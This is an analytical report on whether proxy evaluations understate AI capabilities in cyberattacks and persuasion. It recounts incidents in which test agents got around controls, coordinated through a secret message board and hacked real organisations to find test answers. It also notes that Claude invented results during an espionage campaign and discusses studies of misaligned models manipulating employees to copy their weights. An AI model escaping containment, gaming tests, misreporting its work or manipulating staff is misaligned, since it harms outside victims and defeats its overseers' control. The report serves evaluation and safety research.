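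The attackers also made up for a weakness that the tests had found. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reported in July that the models struggled to keep to a coherent long-term plan when they met unexpected obstacles. In the campaign, the attackers' own software divided the operation into small tasks, tracked progress and moved it from one phase to the next, so Claude had to plan less. Claude also sometimes invented results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, but the operators had to check what it told them and caught some of these errors.

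Anthropic did run a similar test, which it considered the most realistic of its tests. It gave Opus 4 software that helped it organise an attack on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. But it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, and it didn't run the test on Sonnet 4. The system card therefore didn't show how close Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 was to conducting a whole operation with such help.

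Anthropic described the challenges on attacking insecure software as effective for ruling out risk, because it thought consistent success on them was probably a minimum requirement for meaningful help in real operations. That assumption was probably too strong. Opus 4 solved five of the nine challenges and Sonnet 4 solved three, so neither succeeded consistently. Yet if the attackers used either model, it carried out most of the work in several real intrusions. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools and had little need of advanced attack programs.

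Whether the overall conclusion was wrong depends on what "catastrophically risky" means. The campaign was serious, but a handful of intrusions is far less severe than the economic catastrophes in Anthropic's threat model. It is also unclear how much Claude helped the attackers, since nobody knows how many organisations they would have broken into without it.

The estimate of 80 to 90 percent also has limits, because Anthropic can see only what its customers do with Claude. If the attackers did work elsewhere, such as building the software that directed Claude, the company could have missed much of it and overstated Claude's share of the work.

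### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that was running with reduced safeguards.

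The agents attacked a real company without being told to. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. METR concluded in August that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Although this safe exercise ended in a real attack, proxy evaluations had not understated what such models could do. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol a High rating in cybersecurity, and AISI had already seen the older GPT-5.5 take over a simulated company network.

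The claim that failed was a control claim, that the agents could not get out. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's article *OpenAI* adds that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that the company regards the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Even a perfect capability evaluation might not have predicted what these agents would do without being asked.

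The breach is a reason to re-examine OpenAI's earlier judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol was below its Critical threshold, which covers new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. A model of similar scale had led an attack on a real company without anyone asking it to. This doesn't refute the judgment, because the model was a research model, not Sol, and a successful break-in doesn't by itself show that the target was well protected or the attack new.

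The number of agents matters too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a review by METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, which focused on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack, so their success is weak evidence about what one copy of the model could do alone. At OpenAI's request, the reviewers looked only at events between 7 and 13 July, so their account doesn't cover how the behaviour developed from May onwards.

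Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the internet on three occasions, the earliest in April, and hacked three real organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and they reached the internet from the systems of Irregular, an outside company running tests for Anthropic.

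The earlier results were high in this case too. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber results in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each solved every one of 35 Cybench challenges. Those scores gave Anthropic no basis for claiming that Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, later models from the same families, could not break into a poorly protected company.

These incidents let evaluators compare test scores with results against real targets, which they can't normally do. Models that had done well in simulations also succeeded against real organisations, so high scores on cyber tests are a more credible warning. The incidents don't help in judging low scores, because none of the models involved is known to have scored poorly.

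### What the tests left out

The cases suggest five reasons why a proxy may understate what a system can do, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others:

| Cause | Where it appeared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tools | Meta's tests without a debugger or a way to calculate | The same models did far better on the same tasks with tools |
| Artificial format | Answers without reasoning, and instructions that omitted the goal | Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly raised one model's score |
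| Skills tested in isolation | Claude's separate hacking challenges | One real campaign, with the model inferred from dates |
| Many agents acting together | The 2025 campaign and the Hugging Face breach | Two incidents, with no comparison to a single agent |
| Human help | The 2025 campaign and Big Sleep | No comparison to the same work without people |

Meta's instructions left out that the model had to exploit a flaw, and at first so did Naptime's. In another experiment, Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a flaw and exploit it, and its score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The model already had the tools, so the vague instructions alone had hidden much of what it could do. An attacker would know the goal and include it in the instructions.

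Missing tools and artificial formats make a model fail a proxy it could pass. Evaluators can check for both by changing the setup and rerunning the test, which takes fairly little effort when the test is automated. They may still end each attempt too early. When Glazunov and Brand let Gemini 1.5 Pro take 32 steps per attempt instead of 16, its score on the original memory corruption tests rose from 0.60 to 0.76.

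The remaining causes can mislead even when the score is accurate, because the tested system is only part of what an attacker would use. A model that is mediocre at hacking on its own may be part of a very effective team.

The team adds more if its members share their progress. If 700 agents worked separately and each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of completing an attack, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 7 percent. If each agent could continue from the furthest point any of them had reached, the group would have the same advantage as an attacker who keeps the progress made before a failure, so giving the agents a message board could improve their chances more than using a better model.

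To test for this, evaluators could give a group of agents a shared workspace and compare the group's results with those of the same number of agents working separately. For the danger that Anthropic described, they could ask experts to attack many simulated networks, with and without a model, and count how many networks each expert took over per hour of work. An expert who took over five times as many networks per hour with the model would have an uplift of 5, even if the model could not take over any of the networks by itself.

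### Why the cases give no error rate

Only Meta's tests clearly understated what particular models could do, and the espionage campaign is a partial case. We can't infer from these cases how often proxy evaluations are wrong, because some errors are much more likely to be discovered than others.

If a developer correctly says that a model can't help with an attack, nothing happens and nobody writes about it. If the claim is false, the error comes to light only if somebody uses the ability and gets noticed, or if a researcher repeats the test under better conditions. The expected number of known errors is

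known errors = number of claims × share that are false × chance that a false claim comes to light.

Suppose developers have made 200 inability claims and two are known to be false. If half of all false claims are discovered, about four were false, an error rate of 2 percent. If only one in 50 is discovered, about 100 were false, an error rate of 50 percent. The two known cases don't show which rate is right. Nobody has counted the claims either, and many developers make them only implicitly, by releasing a model.

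Understated results are also easier to discover in some fields than in others. Google could repeat Meta's tests on ordinary computers, and a break-in often leaves records that investigators can examine. In biology, a more realistic comparison requires a laboratory trial like Active Site's. All the cases here concern computer security, perhaps only because errors are easier to find there.

Whether misuse is detected also depends on how the attackers run the model. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the attackers used a service that it could monitor. If they had downloaded a model and run it on their own machines, the developer would have had no records of their activity, and the victims might never have known that AI was involved.

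Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including in hacking and biology. All but one of the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable and Mythos classes, which is a reason not to dismiss the weaker models. But the report can include only the operations that Anthropic noticed, and attackers may have avoided the strongest models because access was restricted or because they expected closer monitoring.

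Researchers also choose which evaluations to repeat. Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's tests because they suspected that the format had lowered the scores, and a finding that tools made no difference would have attracted much less attention. Their result shows how large an understatement can be, but not how common such understatements are.

A better estimate would start from a random sample of tests that models had failed. An independent group could rerun each test on the same model, with better tools, clearer instructions and more time, and count how often the conclusion changed. Developers would have to keep old models available, and the group would have to publish all its results, including the failures it confirmed. This would measure how often evaluators wrongly report that a model can't pass a proxy. It would leave open how often a model that really can't pass is still useful to an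 attacker, as Claude may have been in 2025, because rerunning the proxy can't show what the attacker would contribute.

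## Do laboratory persuasion studies show how far AI can influence people in the world?

Persuasion is easier to test than an attack on a power grid, because evaluators can safely ask a model to change a participant's mind about a real policy. But people worry about larger harms, such as a model swinging an election or talking an employee into giving it access to a secure system. Evaluators still need a proxy for those, usually a short conversation with a paid participant.

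*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a typical design with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is their average final rating minus the average in a control group that had no such conversation.

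The effect was 10.6 points with the most effective instructions, which told the model to supply facts and evidence. That figure is an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everybody might have moved by about 10 points, or a fifth of them by about 50.

Outside an experiment, a persuader also has to reach people, hold their attention, compete with rival messages and have an effect that lasts until they act. A rough estimate of its influence would be

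people influenced = people reached × share who engage × share persuaded × share still persuaded when they act.

Suppose a campaign reaches 10 million people and 1 percent of them talk to its chatbot. If the chatbot persuades 10 percent of those, and 40 percent of the people it persuades still agree on election day, the campaign gains 4,000 votes. The usual experiment measures only the persuasion step. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would gain the campaign another 4,000 votes, as would an advert that got twice as many people to talk to the chatbot.

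### The same model with better instructions

A low persuasion score may reflect how the evaluators set up the model. In the 2025 experiments, telling the models to use facts raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a participant's opinion most, and then sent the participant that reply. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer that tested the small model without this help would have missed about a third of the effect.

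The best instructions also differ between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same fact-based instructions on four models. The instructions slightly increased the persuasive effects of three models but cut GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Evaluators who used only these instructions would have understated how persuasive GPT-4.1 could be.

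### Models against human persuaders

Early in 2025, chatbots seemed about as persuasive as political adverts. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no consistent advantage over the adverts.

Later models did better. In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared how chatbots and a video advert changed support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower state-college fees charged to residents. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the advert raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert. The second comparison is weaker because the advert's figure came from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants.

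Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set a much harder human baseline. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also held a tournament to find unusually persuasive members of the public, and hired professional canvassers. Every group did worse than the models:

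| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the models supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at the debaters' speed and at about the same length, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

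This makes it harder to predict how models would compare with human campaigners elsewhere. A model can't deliver 294 words instantly in a spoken conversation, and many people wouldn't read that much in a text message from a stranger. The experiment also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in text, while a real campaigner could prepare messages in advance. Still, the results make it very hard for a developer to claim that a leading model can't change opinions in a written conversation.

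### From opinions to actions

People can agree with a campaign without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

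The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points.

Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.18. With so few strategies, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong. In the first experiment, the correlation across 15 combinations of model and conversation type was 0.05, with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.5. These results give evaluators little reason to use one effect as a proxy for the other, though they don't prove that the two are unrelated.

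A further analysis found that the models changed opinions mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who had. A campaign can win an election by getting its existing supporters to vote. A model could help with that without changing anyone's mind, so failing a test of opinion change wouldn't show that the model can't help a campaign win.

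The debater study also included an experiment with real money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Those who talked to the model gave about 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. But the canvassers had to type, and might have done better in person.

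Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are real actions, but they require little effort or money. Participants also acted within minutes of the conversation, while still in a paid study. Neither experiment shows whether a model could get somebody to change their vote or make a large donation.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The advert study found a similar or slower decline. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants, the chatbots' effect fell from 0.36 points to 0.21 after five weeks, and the advert-style video's effect fell by about the same proportion.

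Much less of the effect remained after a longer gap. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants from the debater study again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

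During those months, participants returned to their ordinary lives and presumably heard other views. The follow-up is therefore a more realistic test than the first questionnaire, although it still measures the effect of only one conversation. A campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before a vote, or repeat them.

Suppose a model talks to someone once a month, each conversation adds 10 points, and 40 percent of the total effect remains a month later. The effect would eventually vary between about 7 points just before each conversation and 17 points just after. Later conversations might add less than the first because the person has already heard the arguments, or more because they have come to trust the model. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future studies should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

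### What it costs to reach people

Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of getting people's attention in their 2025 study. They placed adverts on Meta's social networks inviting people to talk to a chatbot, then ran the adverts again with an offer of $1 for taking part. They also worked out the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. For comparison, they estimated the cost of video adverts that viewers can't skip. The calculation is

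cost per persuaded voter = cost per person exposed / share of those people persuaded.

| Method | Cost per person exposed | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

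The chatbots look cheaper mainly because the calculation cuts the adverts' laboratory effect by 99 percent and leaves the chatbots' effect unchanged. Both had a lasting effect of about 5 points in the experiment. Twelve experts estimated how much of an advert's effect would survive outside the experiment, where people pay less attention. Their median answer was 14 percent, but the calculation uses the lowest answer, 1 percent.

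With the median answer, an advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbots would cost roughly seven to ten times as much. If the chatbots also kept only 14 percent of their effect, their cost would rise to between about $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, since people recruited through Prolific seemed more willing to engage than those from Meta. People who choose to start a conversation are probably more attentive than people waiting for an advert to end, so the right discount may be smaller for chatbots than for adverts, but nobody measured it.

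A campaign that has to attract people to a new chatbot would also struggle to reach many of them. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 (less than 1 percent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. This matters much less to a company that already runs a popular chatbot, or to somebody who secretly gains control of it, because they could influence its existing users without advertising. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

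### Is the laboratory easier or harder?

Many features of these experiments make persuasion easier than it is outside the lab. Researchers pay participants to read the messages, nobody argues for the other side, and participants give their opinions immediately afterwards. If a well-prepared model couldn't change opinions under these conditions, it would be unlikely to do so in a similar conversation with a distracted voter.

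Other features of laboratory studies make persuasion harder. Participants usually talk for only a few minutes with a model they don't know, while somebody who has used a chatbot every day for months may trust it and have told it what worries them. Researchers also can't ethically let a model threaten participants, ruin their friendships or persuade them to make a dangerous medical decision. The topic may matter too, because people may have firm views on immigration and none on a new financial product.

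The experiment is an easier version of one threat task, persuading a stranger in a short political conversation, so a null result would be fairly good evidence that the model can't do that. It would be much weaker evidence about the influence of a companion chatbot, or of thousands of automated accounts that make an unpopular opinion look common without persuading anyone in a conversation.

Even for short conversations, a null result can depend on what evaluators compare the model with. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read cards that argued for one side. They could then take an action that seemed real,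 such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

The model had clear advantages over the cards on investments, but few on supplements. The supplement cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because participants believed they contained reviews from other users, so the model could have influenced people even where it did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues also think that safeguards on health topics may have made the model less engaging, in which case some of the poor result was due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

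Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A developer that tested only British participants on health questions could easily have concluded that the model was much less persuasive than it was elsewhere.

### How developers test persuasion and manipulation

Developers have disagreed about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. OpenAI rated its model o1 "medium" for persuasion in 2024. Chen and colleagues criticise this rating because it relied mainly on people's judgements of how persuasive the model's messages were, which rarely correlate with how much the messages change opinions. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework, so under that version no persuasion result could place a model at the High or Critical threshold.

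Google DeepMind moved towards more testing. Its November 2025 safety framework report on Gemini 3 Pro included manipulation results, and the nine experiments extend that work. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts. In two versions of the experiment, they gave the model a hidden goal, and in one of those they also told it to use manipulative techniques.

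The model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3 percent of its replies about public policy when told to, and in 8.8 percent otherwise. On most measures, though, participants did not differ significantly in how often they changed their beliefs or acted with and without that instruction. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's rare use of manipulative techniques that it has little influence, since it may persuade people just as well without them.

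Some evaluators replace the human participants with another model. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), o4-mini plays a voter while other models try to change its stated opinion, and nearly all of them succeed more than half the time. This kind of test is cheap and easy to repeat, but its results depend on how readily o4-mini changes its answer. Without a comparison with people, neither a high nor a low score shows how a human voter would respond.

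### An inability argument for manipulation

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case for a different threat, in which a model with its own goals works inside the company that developed it. The model might persuade, deceive, bribe or blackmail an employee into giving it more access or copying its parameters to an outside computer.

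Dassanayake and colleagues' direct inability argument requires evaluators to give the model realistic manipulation tasks with human participants. Evaluators should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and check that it isn't deliberately underperforming. As an example of a passing result, the researchers suggest 99 percent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 percent of the time on each task.

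If the attempts are independent and none succeeds, evaluators need n attempts such that

0.999^n ≤ 0.01,

which gives about 4,600 attempts per task. If one attempt succeeds, they need about 6,600. With short conversations, that is affordable. At the Prolific price of $2.39 per conversation, 4,600 would cost about $11,000. But an employee might come to trust a model over months of working with it. To give 4,600 people just one month each with the model would take almost 400 years of participation in total.

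Passing would show that the model very rarely succeeds on these tasks with people like the participants. Evaluators would still have to argue that the company's own staff are no easier to manipulate. Staff may know more about the risks than volunteers do, but they also have reasons to trust a model that has helped them before, and the model could use their real secrets against them. Ethical limits make it hard to include convincing blackmail in the tasks.

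A success rate of 0.1 percent per attempt can also be too high. If a model tried to persuade 2,000 employees at that rate, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed with at least one of them about 86 percent of the time. Dassanayake and colleagues give one in a million per year as an example of an acceptable risk that a model copies its own parameters out of the company. A test that only shows the success rate is below one in a thousand per attempt can't by itself establish a risk that low, even if the model makes a single attempt each year. The developer would need a much stricter test, or safeguards that stop the model after it has persuaded someone.

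The indirect argument is that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues name three such abilities: knowledge of its own situation, long-term planning, and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. They recommend the direct argument where possible, because the indirect one also assumes that the list covers every way the model could succeed.

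The political experiments are a reason to doubt that assumption. In the 2025 study, giving models personal information about participants made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive, a much smaller gain than from telling the models to supply facts. A model that understood little about a person might therefore still persuade them by making many relevant claims. Getting an employee to break security rules may require understanding the person better than changing a stranger's view of a policy does, but the developer would have to show this.

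The 0.1 percent criterion is also hard to apply to mass political persuasion. An employee would almost never hand over a password by chance, but voters often change their minds for reasons unrelated to the model, so evaluators have to compare those who talked to it with a control group. If about half of each group supports a policy, measuring the model's effect to within 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 1.9 million people per group, or fewer if evaluators adjust for participants' earlier opinions. A smaller study could miss an effect of that size, which would change 10,000 people's opinions if 10 million talked to the model.
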